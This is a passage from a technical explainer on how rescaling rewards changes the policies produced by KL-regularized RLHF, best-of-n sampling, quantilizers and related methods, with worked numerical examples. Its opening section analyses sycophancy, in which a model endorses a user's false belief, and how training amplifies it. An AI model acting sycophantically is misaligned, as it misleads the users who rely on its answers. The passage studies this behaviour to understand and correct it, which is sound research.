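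### Which scale favors agreement?

Shapira and colleagues developed the formula to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false. They trace sycophancy to annotators who favor agreeable answers. But a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee that agreeable answers have a higher average reward, because a few outputs that lose almost every comparison can pull the average log-odds down.

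For example, suppose every correction has a reward of 0. Suppose also that 80 percent of the agreeing outputs beat a correction 70 percent of the time, and the rest beat one only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreeing outputs then win 56 percent of comparisons, yet their average log-odds reward is −0.70. If a developer trains on the log-odds reward with β above about 4.9, agreement becomes less common. If the developer instead trains on the probability of beating a correction, an increasing transform of the same reward, agreement becomes more common at every β. The probability scale limits how much the very bad outputs can count against the agreeing group.

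Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set. In these prompts, the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 outputs, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the outputs. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing outputs had the higher average score. The researchers acknowledge that some of that gap may come from tone, because an instruction to be supportive can change more than whether the output agrees.

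They then drew several outputs per prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more outputs made the kept output agree more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the other prompts. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

These results support the predicted direction, but they do not test the effect of scale. Picking the highest-scoring output depends only on the ranking, so squaring positive scores would not have changed the selected outputs. It could only have changed how the prompts were grouped, since the researchers sorted them by average score. No one has measured how often a change of scale would reverse the effect in reinforcement learning.

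Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from increasing the behavior. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every output that shows the behavior, and the amount is

β × ln( average of exp(r/β) with the behavior / average without it ),

or zero if that is negative. Among policies that do not make the behavior more common, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum. For B in the example, the amount is 0.35 at β = 1. The corrected rewards are (0, 0.65, 2), and the best policy is (0.314, 0.300, 0.386). The correction keeps the ranking of all three outputs, so here it is itself an increasing transform. The squared rewards need no correction, because B already becomes less common.

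### Some prompts get more of the KL than others

Training covers many prompts with one penalty weight, so a transform can also change which prompts' outputs move furthest from π₀. As 1/β rises, according to Dong and colleagues, the KL divergence of the tilted policy grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward under that policy. For a weak tilt, this variance is close to its value under π₀. Adding up the growth from zero gives

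KL(π*‖π₀) ≈ Var(r) / (2β²).

The variance in the example is 0.45. At β = 4 the approximation gives 0.014, and the exact value is 0.016. At β = 1 it gives 0.23, noticeably below the exact 0.30.

*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a matching identity for the gain in average reward. For a weak tilt, the gain is about Var(r)/β, so prompts with more variable rewards gain more and move further. Dividing the growth rate of average reward by that of KL divergence shows that, at the margin, each unit of divergence raises average reward by exactly β on every prompt. A shared penalty weight therefore puts divergence where it raises average reward the most.

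In this example, two prompts each have three responses with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are (0, 1, 2) for the first prompt and (2, 3, 4) for the second. Both prompts get the same KL divergence because their reward variances are equal. Squaring the rewards gives (0, 1, 4) and (4, 9, 16), with variances of 1.41 and 14.61. Under a weak tilt, the second prompt then gets about ten times as much divergence as the first.

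The square function is steeper at higher rewards, so it widens the gaps more on the second prompt. In general, if a prompt's rewards are close together, a transform multiplies their variance by about the square of its slope at that reward level. A transform that flattens at high rewards, such as the square root, moves divergence toward prompts with low rewards.

For rewards fitted to comparisons within prompts, this tenfold difference may come entirely from the arbitrary constant on each prompt.

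Some training methods deliberately rescale each prompt's rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The variant Dr.GRPO omits the division. Standardizing rewards under π₀ would give every prompt a reward variance of 1 and a weak-tilt divergence of about 1/(2β²), whatever the original spread. GRPO instead computes the standard deviation from the current policy's outputs, so the scaling changes during training.

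Zhou and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the values given to rare results on prompts where almost all outputs are correct or incorrect. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, a single correct output gets a standardized reward of 2.47. If half the outputs are correct, each correct one gets 0.94. Without the division, the two values are 0.875 and 0.5. Zhou and colleagues instead divide by the larger of the share correct and the share incorrect, which gives a correct output a value of 1 in both cases. Their method was more accurate than its competitors on most benchmarks, but it also changes how the model updates on each token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaling.

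### What the order still guarantees

For any increasing transform g, the tilting factor exp(g(r)/β)/Z is larger for outputs with higher rewards. In the example, the factors for A, B and C are 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43 with the original rewards and 0.15, 0.40 and 7.94 with the squared ones. The factors always average 1 under π₀, so the best output must gain probability and the worst must lose it, unless all rewards are equal. The order of the rewards doesn't determine whether outputs in between gain or lose probability. B, for example, gains probability with the original rewards but loses it with the squared ones.

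The order also guarantees that the policy is at least as likely as π₀ to exceed any reward threshold, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance:

1. Choose a threshold. Every output above it has a larger factor than every output at or below it.
2. The average factor over all outputs is 1, so the average over those above the threshold is at least 1.
3. The total probability above the threshold therefore cannot fall.

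Under π₀, the probability of a reward of at least 1 is 0.40. It rises to 0.72 with the original rewards, 0.91 with squared rewards and 0.67 with square roots. The probability of C rises from 0.10 to 0.34, 0.79 and 0.23, respectively. The average original reward therefore also rises, even when training uses the squared rewards or square roots instead.

These guarantees compare each trained policy with π₀ and don't establish which transform is best. They also cover only the reward that the developer transforms, not true quality.

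### The same KL, different average rewards

At β = 1, squaring gives the highest average original reward, 1.71, but its KL divergence is more than four times that of the unsquared rewards. It is fairer to adjust β so that every policy has the same divergence. Setting the divergence to 0.297, the value for the original rewards at β = 1, gives these results:

| Scale used for training | β | Policy (A, B, C) | Average r | Average r² | Average √r |
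|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.00 | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | **1.064** | 1.750 | 0.864 |
| r² | 2.10 | (0.342, 0.275, 0.382) | 1.040 | **1.805** | 0.816 |
| √r | 0.72 | (0.239, 0.478, 0.283) | 1.044 | 1.610 | **0.878** |

Each policy has the highest average reward on the scale used to train it. This follows from the result for a fixed KL budget, which *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes geometrically. The set of policies at a fixed divergence touches the line of highest average reward at a single point, which is the tilt by the same reward.

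Even at equal divergence, training on r raises the probability of B, the side behavior, from 0.30 to 0.379, while training on r² lowers it to 0.275. The reversal therefore does not happen merely because squaring strengthens the tilt.

Dominance does not rank the first two policies either, so choosing between them requires cardinal information. The first is more likely to produce a reward of at least 1 (0.72 against 0.66), but the second is more likely to produce a reward of 2 (0.38 against 0.34).

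The loss in average r is small here. Training on r raises it by 0.564 above the reference policy's 0.5, and the other scales achieve about 96 percent of that. For weak tilts, the loss has a simple formula. Using r itself as the trait in Shapira and colleagues' approximation, together with the variance formula for the divergence, gives

gain in average r ≈ correlation of r and g(r) × standard deviation of r × √(2 KL),

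with the correlation and standard deviation taken under π₀. Training directly on r has a correlation of 1. In the example, the correlation with r is 0.94 for r² and 0.98 for √r, so a weak tilt loses about 6 or 2 percent of the possible gain. A transform loses much more if it stretches a few rare rewards so far that its correlation with r becomes small.

### Changing the penalty acts like transforming the reward

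KL divergence is one of many ways to measure a policy's distance from π₀. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) considers a broader family, the f-divergences, as a way to balance reward against the diversity of outputs. Each member of the family has the form

D_f(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) f( π(y)/π₀(y) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the usual KL divergence. To find the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β × D_f, write t(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y):

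1. Adding a little probability to output y changes the objective by r(y) − β f′(t(y)) per unit of probability.
2. At the best policy, this quantity has the same value λ for every output with positive probability. Otherwise, moving probability from an output with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the objective.
3. Solving for the ratio gives t(y) = (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

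If f is strictly convex, its slope f′ and the inverse of f′ are both increasing. The ratio then rises with reward, as it does under KL, and the dominance proof still works. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove the formula for penalties that keep every output's probability above zero. They note that adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards still leaves the best policy unchanged, because λ rises by the same constant.

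What differs between penalties is the shape of the function from reward to ratio. For the χ² penalty, f(t) = (t − 1)² and f′(t) = 2(t − 1), so

t(y) = 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2β).

The average ratio must be 1, so λ equals the average reward under π₀, which is 0.5. At β = 1 the ratios are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the best policy is (0.45, 0.375, 0.175). If β falls below 0.25, the formula would give A a negative probability, so A gets zero instead and λ has to be recalculated from B and C.

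Forward KL reverses the roles of the two policies and penalizes KL(π₀‖π). Here f(t) = −ln t and f′(t) = −1/t, so t(y) = β/(λ − r(y)). At β = 1 the probabilities sum to one when

0.6/λ + 0.3/(λ − 1) + 0.1/(λ − 2) = 1.

The solution above the highest reward is λ = 2.208, which gives the policy (0.272, 0.248, 0.480). Forward KL makes B less common than it is under π₀, while the usual KL makes it more common. Changing the penalty can therefore change whether a side behavior becomes more or less common, even with the same reward.

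Any of these policies is also the best policy for some transformed reward under the usual KL penalty. That reward is β ln t(y) plus a constant. Setting A's reward to zero gives the following comparison at β = 1:

| Penalty used with (0, 1, 2) | Best policy (A, B, C) | Rewards with the same best policy under KL |
|---|---|---|
| χ² plus KL | (0.498, 0.349, 0.153) | (0, 0.34, 0.61) |
| χ² | (0.450, 0.375, 0.175) | (0, 0.51, 0.85) |
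| KL | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Forward KL | (0.272, 0.248, 0.480) | (0, 0.60, 2.36) |

The χ² penalty acts like a transform that compresses high rewards, since its second step is smaller than its first. Forward KL stretches them, with a second step 2.9 times the first, close to the factor of 3 that squaring produces. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sum of χ² and KL reduced over-optimization, where a policy scores well on a learned reward but does worse in reality. One possible reason, based on the table, is that the added χ² penalty limits how strongly the policy favors the highest scores.

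The difference is larger when rewards have no upper limit. Under χ², the equivalent KL reward grows only like the logarithm of the original reward. Under forward KL, λ must exceed every reward, so an unbounded reward has no best policy at any β. A policy can move 1 percent of its probability to arbitrarily rare outputs at a forward KL of at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If those outputs have high enough rewards, the gain in expected reward exceeds the penalty, whatever β is. A normally distributed reward has a best policy at every β under the usual KL, but none under forward KL.

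Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the equivalent transform for forward KL. Their proposition states that the reward

−β ln(λ − r) + constant

has the same best policy under the usual KL as r has under forward KL. The transform is strictly increasing and convex, which means that its slope grows as r approaches λ. They also derive the reverse conversion, from the usual KL to forward KL:

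λ − βZ exp(−r/β).

This transform is increasing and concave, so it compresses high rewards to offset forward KL's stretching.

The equivalence depends on the prompt, because λ depends on all the prompt's rewards and reference probabilities. Suppose a second prompt has the same rewards, (0, 1, 2), but reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Then λ is 2.757 instead of 2.208, and the equivalent KL rewards are (0, 0.45, 1.29) instead of (0, 0.60, 2.36). No single transform could work for both prompts, even after adjusting β and adding a constant for each prompt, because the gap between the second and third rewards is 2.9 times the gap between the first and second on the first prompt, but 1.9 times on the second prompt. To reproduce forward KL by changing the reward, a developer would need to calculate λ separately for every prompt.

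## When is the order of rewards enough to pick the best policy?

A developer can keep a policy near π₀ without a penalty by limiting how far it may move and maximizing expected reward within that limit. Under some limits, the order of the rewards is enough to find the best policy. The order is not enough under a KL budget, and in some tasks the sizes of the reward gaps matter even without a limit.

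### Policies as lotteries

For a single prompt, a policy is a lottery whose prizes are outputs. We can't always tell which lottery is better from the ranking of the outputs alone, as the earlier comparison of always producing B with a coin toss between A and C showed.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries:

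- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if L is at least as good as M, this stays true after mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

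A person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when the expected value of some utility function ranks all lotteries the same way. That function is unique up to a positive affine transform.

Continuity also lets us measure utility. We can find the probability p at which the person is indifferent between a certain B and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If we set u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1, the lottery's expected utility is p, so u(B) = p. If we choose other values for u(A) and u(C), u(B) is still the same fraction of the way between them. That fraction is 0.5 for the rewards (0, 1, 2), 0.25 for their squares and 0.71 for their square roots. All three scales rank the single outputs the same way, but they differ in how large a chance of C is worth as much as a certain B.

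Annotators who compare outputs in pairs don't say whether they would accept a coin toss between A and C in place of B. Even if a Bradley–Terry fit places B halfway between A and C, that doesn't show that they would. Philosophers also disagree about what a utility measured with lotteries means. Some take it to measure a real quantity such as strength of desire, and others treat it as a convenient summary of preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

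People often violate Independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 66 percent chance of $2,400 has become a 66 percent chance of nothing in both options, so no utility function fits both preferences.

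The KL-penalized objective violates Independence too. With the rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, a policy that always produces B scores −0.20 and one that always produces C scores −0.30. Independence would require a coin toss between B and C to be no better than B. But the coin toss scores 0.44, because spreading the probability reduces the divergence from π₀. So no utility function over outputs can reproduce the penalized ranking of policies. The rest of this section leaves out the penalty and covers which policy has the highest expected reward among those a developer allows.

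### The dominance test

Two policies can be compared using only the order of rewards when one first-order dominates the other, meaning it is at least as likely to exceed any given reward threshold. Policy P has at least as high an expected transformed reward as policy Q under every strictly increasing transform g exactly when P dominates Q.

List the distinct reward values in increasing order as r₀ < r₁ < … < r_m. Every output earns at least g(r₀), and an output that reaches r₁ earns the step from g(r₀) to g(r₁) as well, and so on up the list. The expected transformed reward is therefore

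g(r₀) + Σ [g(r_k) − g(r_{k−1})] × P(reward at least r_k),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to m. The proof follows from comparing this expression for the two policies:

1. Suppose P dominates Q. Each step in g is positive, and P is at least as likely as Q to reach each value, so no term is smaller for P. If P is strictly more likely to reach some value, its total is strictly higher.
2. Suppose P does not dominate Q. Then Q is more likely to reach some value r_k. Choose a g whose step up to r_k is enormous and whose other steps are tiny. That one term decides the comparison, and Q wins.

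In the example, always producing B guarantees a reward of at least 1 but never reaches 2. Tossing a coin between A and C gives at least 2 half the time and less than 1 otherwise. Neither policy dominates the other, so which one has the higher expected reward depends on the transform.

With three reward values, all that matters about a transform is the ratio of its upper step to its lower step. Write s for this ratio, which is 1 for the original rewards, 3 for the squares and 0.41 for the square roots. Apart from the zero point and the unit, the expected transformed reward is

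P(B or C) + s × P(C).

Always producing B scores 1 and the coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5s, so B is better whenever s is below 1. A developer who knows only that s is at most 1 can therefore choose B without risking the worse option. Partial knowledge of the gaps between rewards can settle a comparison even when the order of rewards does not.

By the same theorem, a policy is the best in a set under every increasing transform exactly when it dominates every other policy in the set. If it doesn't dominate some other policy, a transform with one large enough step makes that other policy better. Equivalently, for every reward value, the policy must maximize the probability of getting at least that reward. In the example, it must make both C and "B or C" as likely as the limit allows.

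With no limit, always producing C does both. When rewards take only two values, such as correct and incorrect, there is only one probability to maximize, so the order is enough under any limit for which a best policy exists.

### Capping how much more likely an output can become

Suppose a developer allows no output to become more than twice as likely as under π₀. C can then have probability at most 0.2 and B at most 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for A when both are at their limits. The policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gives C its highest allowed probability and B and C together their highest allowed total, 0.8. It therefore dominates every other policy under the cap, and squaring the rewards or taking their square roots does not change which policy is best.

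The same procedure works for any list of outputs and any cap. It gives the highest-reward output as much probability as the cap allows, then continues down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one. No allowed policy can put more probability on outputs above any given reward threshold. Tied outputs can share their probability in any way that respects the cap.

Jessica Taylor proposed policies of this form and called them quantilizers. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, ranked by expected utility. For q = 0.5, the top half of π₀ contains all of C's probability of 0.1, all of B's 0.3, and 0.1 from A's 0.6. Dividing by 0.5 gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) again, because sampling from the top half is equivalent to capping every ratio at 2.

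Taylor wanted to limit the damage from things that the utility function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports her guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This holds for any nonnegative cost, because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. Suppose C in the example has a hidden flaw that costs 10 units. The expected cost is then 1 under π₀, 2 under the capped policy, 3.4 under the tilted policy at β = 1, and 10 under a policy that always produces C.

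The cap is also necessary for the guarantee. If the whole cost could fall on any single output, a policy is guaranteed to have at most twice the reference's expected cost only if it makes every output at most twice as likely as the reference does. A quantilizer therefore has the highest expected utility among all policies with the same guarantee, as Taylor proved, and finding it requires only a ranking of the outputs.

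The cap yields a somewhat lower expected reward than a KL budget. The policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has an expected reward of 1.00 and a KL divergence of 0.335 from π₀. A tilted policy with the same divergence reaches 1.10 by giving C a probability of 0.36, well above the cap.

MIRI also warns that quantilizers depend heavily on the reference distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the caps multiply across decisions. If a system makes ten decisions and picks each from the top half, a particular sequence can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference distribution. Expected harm that depends on the whole sequence can grow by the same factor.

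### Limiting how much probability moves

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into another:

TV(π, π₀) = ½ Σ |π(y) − π₀(y)|.

If this distance can be at most 0.2, the best policy is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which moves a probability of 0.2 from A to C. No group of outputs can gain more probability than the distance moved. C rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and "B or C" from 0.4 to 0.6, so both gain the full 0.2 and the policy dominates all others within the limit. With a limit of 0.7, the best policy is (0, 0.2, 0.8), which moves all of A's probability and 0.1 of B's to C.

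A penalty on the same distance requires the gaps. Suppose the objective is expected reward minus β × TV. Moving one unit of probability from an output to C costs β and gains the reward gap between that output and C. The best policy therefore moves all the probability of any output whose gap to C exceeds β, and none from an output whose gap is smaller. At β = 1.5 the three scales give three different results:

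| Rewards of A, B, C | Gap from A to C | Gap from B to C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) |
| Squared (0, 1, 4) | 4 | 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Root (0, 1, 1.41) | 1.41 | 0.41 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

When the developer limits in advance how much probability may move, the ranking determines where it goes, but under the penalty the reward gaps determine how much moves.

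The sizes of the reward gaps also matter when several prompts share one limit. Suppose two equally common prompts have the usual reference probabilities and rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4), and the average distance over both is limited to 0.1. The developer could move 0.2 of the probability on one prompt or divide that movement between them. Moving probability from the worst output to the best gains 2 per unit on both prompts, so every division ties on the original scale. If the rewards are squared, the gains are 4 and 12, so all the movement should go to the second prompt. If their square roots are used, the gains are 1.41 and 0.59, so it should all go to the first. Even a complete ranking of all six outputs therefore can't determine the best division. Capping each output's ratio avoids this problem because the prompts then don't share a limit.

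### Why a KL budget needs the gaps

In the example, no policy dominates all the others under a positive KL budget that is too small to allow the policy that always produces C (below ln 10). The proof shows that the policy with the highest probability of C can't also have the highest probability of "B or C":

1. Make C as likely as the budget allows. A and B must keep their reference ratio of 2 to 1, because any other split adds divergence without making C more likely. C's probability stays below 1, so A still has some.
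2. Shift a small probability ε from A to B. Both outputs have the same ratio to their reference probabilities, so the divergence rises only in proportion to ε².
3. Shift a much smaller amount from C to B. This lowers the divergence in direct proportion to the amount, which is enough to offset the rise in step 2. The new policy is within the budget and has a higher probability of "B or C".

At a budget of 0.297, the divergence of the tilted policy with β = 1, the two goals lead to quite different policies. The best policies for the three reward scales, from the earlier comparison at this divergence, lie between them:

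| What the policy maximizes | Policy (A, B, C) | P(B or C) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | (0.405, 0.203, 0.392) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Average squared reward | (0.342, 0.275, 0.382) | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Average reward | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Average root of reward | (0.239, 0.478, 0.283) | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Probability of B or C | (0.222, 0.584, 0.194) | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The best policy approaches the top row as s, the ratio of the upper step to the lower one, grows without limit, and the bottom row as s shrinks toward zero.

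Under a total variation limit, moving probability to C uses as much of the limit as moving it to B, so there is never a reason to choose B. Under a KL limit, each additional unit of probability on C uses more of the limit as C's ratio to π₀ rises, and eventually the same amount of the limit allows a larger increase in B's probability than in C's. How much of C's probability to give up for a larger increase in B's depends on how much better C is. The argument also works for longer lists of outputs, provided the rewards take at least three values and the limit is too small to put all the probability on the best outputs.

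### When a fixed choice still leads to a lottery

In all the cases so far, the policy was random because of the developer's limit. A policy can also face a lottery because it lacks information. Suppose a model reads only the end of a long prompt, and two equally common prompts differ only at the beginning, where one user says she is an expert and the other says he is a beginner. Outputs A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the expert, and 2, 1 and 0 for the beginner.

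The model must use the same probabilities for both prompts. Always producing A or always producing C earns 2 half the time and 0 half the time, while always producing B earns 1 every time. This is the same choice as in the earlier coin toss, with no penalty and no limit on divergence. On the original scale every policy ties, with square roots B is best, and with squares the best policy never produces B. Each user's ranking of the outputs is the same on all three scales, so knowing both rankings is not enough to pick the best policy.

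Random exploration does not always create this problem. Some training methods make a system pick an output at random a fixed share of the time so that it keeps trying alternatives. Suppose it picks uniformly among A, B and C 10 percent of the time and otherwise follows its chosen policy. The random picks add the same amount to the probability of reaching each reward value, whatever the chosen policy is. A policy that always chooses C therefore still dominates, and the overall probabilities of A, B and C are about (0.033, 0.033, 0.933).

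The gaps between rewards matter again if the noise depends on what the model attempts. Suppose a model can make a safe repair to a program, which always earns 1, or attempt a full rewrite, which earns 2 with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks the program and earns 0. The rewrite is better, with an expected reward of 1.4. If we take square roots of the rewards, the rewrite's expected reward is 0.99 and the repair's is still 1, so the repair becomes slightly better.

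This reversal happens only if the developer transforms the reward of each result before averaging. Transforming the average reward of each action gives √1.4, or 1.18, for the rewrite and 1 for the repair, so the ranking stays the same. Transforming the scores of a reward model that rates an agent's plan before it runs can be like transforming the average, while transforming the scores of a model that rates the result is like transforming before averaging.

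The data people provide may not contain enough information to choose the best policy when outcomes are random. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions can't be told apart using various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. They found that most kinds determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in a known task. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only the order, which can be too little when outcomes are random.

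Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors can be more useful than perfect ones, because the error rates show how far apart the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the errors and on seeing every pair many times.

### Tasks with several steps

When a system earns a reward at every step, applying an increasing transform to each reward can change the best choice even if nothing is random. Suppose one path earns 3 and then 0, and another earns 1 and then 1. The first path has the higher total, 3 against 2. If we take the square root of each step's reward, the totals become 1.73 and 2, so the second path is better. Taking the square root of each total instead would keep the order, since √3 is larger than √2.

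The dominance test explains the reversal. Two paths of equal length rank the same way under every transform of their step rewards exactly when one path has at least as many steps as the other at or above each reward value. The proof is the same as before, with step counts in place of probabilities. Here, (3, 0) has more steps with a reward of at least 3, but (1, 1) has more with a reward of at least 1, so the order of the step rewards does not determine which path ranks higher.

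When paths differ in length, even adding a constant to every step's reward can change which path is best. One step that earns 3 beats three steps that earn 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. If the developer adds 1 to every step's reward, the longer path wins, 4.5 to 4. RLHF usually avoids both problems by giving one reward to the whole output, but they can arise for agents that earn a reward for each action.

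Some methods handle rewards that come only as ranks, such as "bad", "fair" and "good". *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) points out that ranks have no distances between them, so they cannot simply be added up over the steps of a game. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead records how often each rank occurs after an action and bases the action's value on that distribution. To choose between a path with one "good" and one "bad" step and a path with two "fair" steps, the method still needs a rule for comparing the two distributions, and any such rule relies on more than the order of the ranks.

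The order of whole paths, on the other hand, can reveal a lot about how much step rewards differ. Suppose we know which of any two paths has the higher total, and that a path can include steps that earn nothing. If two steps of one kind earn more in total than five steps of another kind, then a step of the first kind earns more than 2.5 times as much. With enough such comparisons, the ranking fixes the ratios between step rewards. Not every task allows these comparisons. Skalse and colleagues show that for path segments in some tasks, the ranking determines the rewards of all possible steps up to a positive multiplier. In others, the ranking stays the same under every increasing transform of the rewards that keeps zero at zero.

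### Potential shaping

A developer can also change the order of step rewards without changing the best policy. The method, called potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s that the system can be in. When an action takes the system from s to s′, the new reward is

r′ = r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. Φ is zero at the end of the task.

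Along any path, the Φ of each situation after the start is added once and subtracted once, and with discounting these terms cancel. Only −Φ at the starting situation remains, which is the same for every path from that start. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping keeps the same optimal policies regardless of how actions lead to new situations.

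For the two paths above, take γ = 1 and let Φ be 0 at the start. Set it to −2 after the step that earns 3 and to 1 after the step that earns 1 on the other path:

| Path | Original rewards | After potential shaping | After square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the step that earns 3 | (3, 0), total 3 | (1, 2), total 3 | (1.73, 0), total 1.73 |
| Through the step that earns 1 | (1, 1), total 2 | (2, 0), total 2 | (1, 1), total 2 |

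Potential shaping makes the first step of the better path look worse, and it gives different rewards to two steps that used to earn the same, which no increasing transform could do. It still leaves the totals and the best path unchanged. Taking the square root of each step reward keeps the rewards in the same order but changes the best path.

For a single-step task, the formula reduces to subtracting Φ of the prompt from the reward of every output. This is the additive constant c(x) that leaves the best policy unchanged under a KL penalty. For tasks with many steps and an entropy bonus of fixed weight, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same best policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by changes that leave each action's average immediate reward the same.

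Those changes matter only when an action can have several results. If an action leads to two situations with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. Taking square roots changes the averages to 0.71 and 1, so two reward functions with the same best policy can have different best policies after the same transform.

Skalse and colleagues also connect potential shaping to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If people compare lotteries over whole paths by expected total reward, their preferences determine the total up to a positive affine transform. They determine the step rewards up to a positive multiplier, potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting situation, and any change to the rewards for steps that the system can never reach. Φ must be equal at all starting situations because a lottery, unlike a policy, can change how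 likely each one is.

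## Why are best-of-n sampling and win-rate objectives unaffected?

Best-of-n sampling and win rates depend only on the order of rewards, so an increasing transform can't affect them. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n outputs from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. A policy's win rate is how often its outputs get a higher reward than outputs of the reference policy. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the best policy also depends on the gaps between rewards.

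### The distribution of the best of n draws

The n draws are random, so best-of-n is itself a random policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its probabilities for outputs that all have different rewards:

1. The kept output scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws score no higher than y. If one draw does so with probability F≤(y), all n do so with probability F≤(y)ⁿ.
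2. In the same way, the kept output scores strictly lower than y with probability F<(y)ⁿ.
3. The difference is the probability that best-of-n returns y itself: F≤(y)ⁿ − F<(y)ⁿ.

In the example, best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.130. All four draws are A or B with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so best-of-4 returns B with probability 0.527 and C with probability 0.344. These probabilities are the same for the original rewards, their squares and their square roots.

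| n | A | B | C | Average original reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.190 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

Best-of-n also maximizes the expected transformed reward among all rules for choosing one of n draws, whichever increasing transform is used. Any other rule's choice from the same draws scores no higher than the best of them, so it can't be more likely to exceed any reward threshold.

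Best-of-n sampling doesn't always give the highest average reward possible at a given KL divergence. At best-of-4's divergence of 0.522, tilting by the original rewards gives probabilities of (0.191, 0.359, 0.450) and an average reward of 1.26, compared with 1.21 for best-of-4. No rule that chooses among four draws could produce the tilted policy, because that policy picks C 45 percent of the time and four draws include C only 34.4 percent of the time.

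### Variants that depend on the scale

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to adding random noise of a fixed scale to each score and keeping the highest total. The noise is more likely to reverse a small gap than a large one, so the size of the gaps matters, unlike in ordinary best-of-n. With two draws and β = 1, C's probability is 0.160 for the original rewards, 0.185 for their squares and 0.143 for their square roots. Ordinary best-of-2 gives 0.190 in all three cases.

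A developer may also train a policy so that the best of k outputs drawn from it has a high expected reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under a KL penalty, this has the same best policy as ordinary training on the transformed reward

S(r) = k ∫ F*(u)^(k−1) du,

where the integral runs up to r and F*(u) is the probability that an output of the best policy scores no higher than u. The transform multiplies each reward gap by k times the chance that the other k − 1 outputs all fall below it. Gaps near the top therefore count for more, but the original gaps remain in the formula.

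For k = 2 and β = 1, the example's rewards (0, 1, 2) become about (0, 0.65, 1.92), and the best policy is (0.324, 0.310, 0.366). If the developer squares the rewards first, C's probability rises to 0.61. Best-of-n sampling from a fixed policy is unaffected by such a change because it does not involve a tradeoff between average reward and a penalty.

### Best-of-n as a tilted policy

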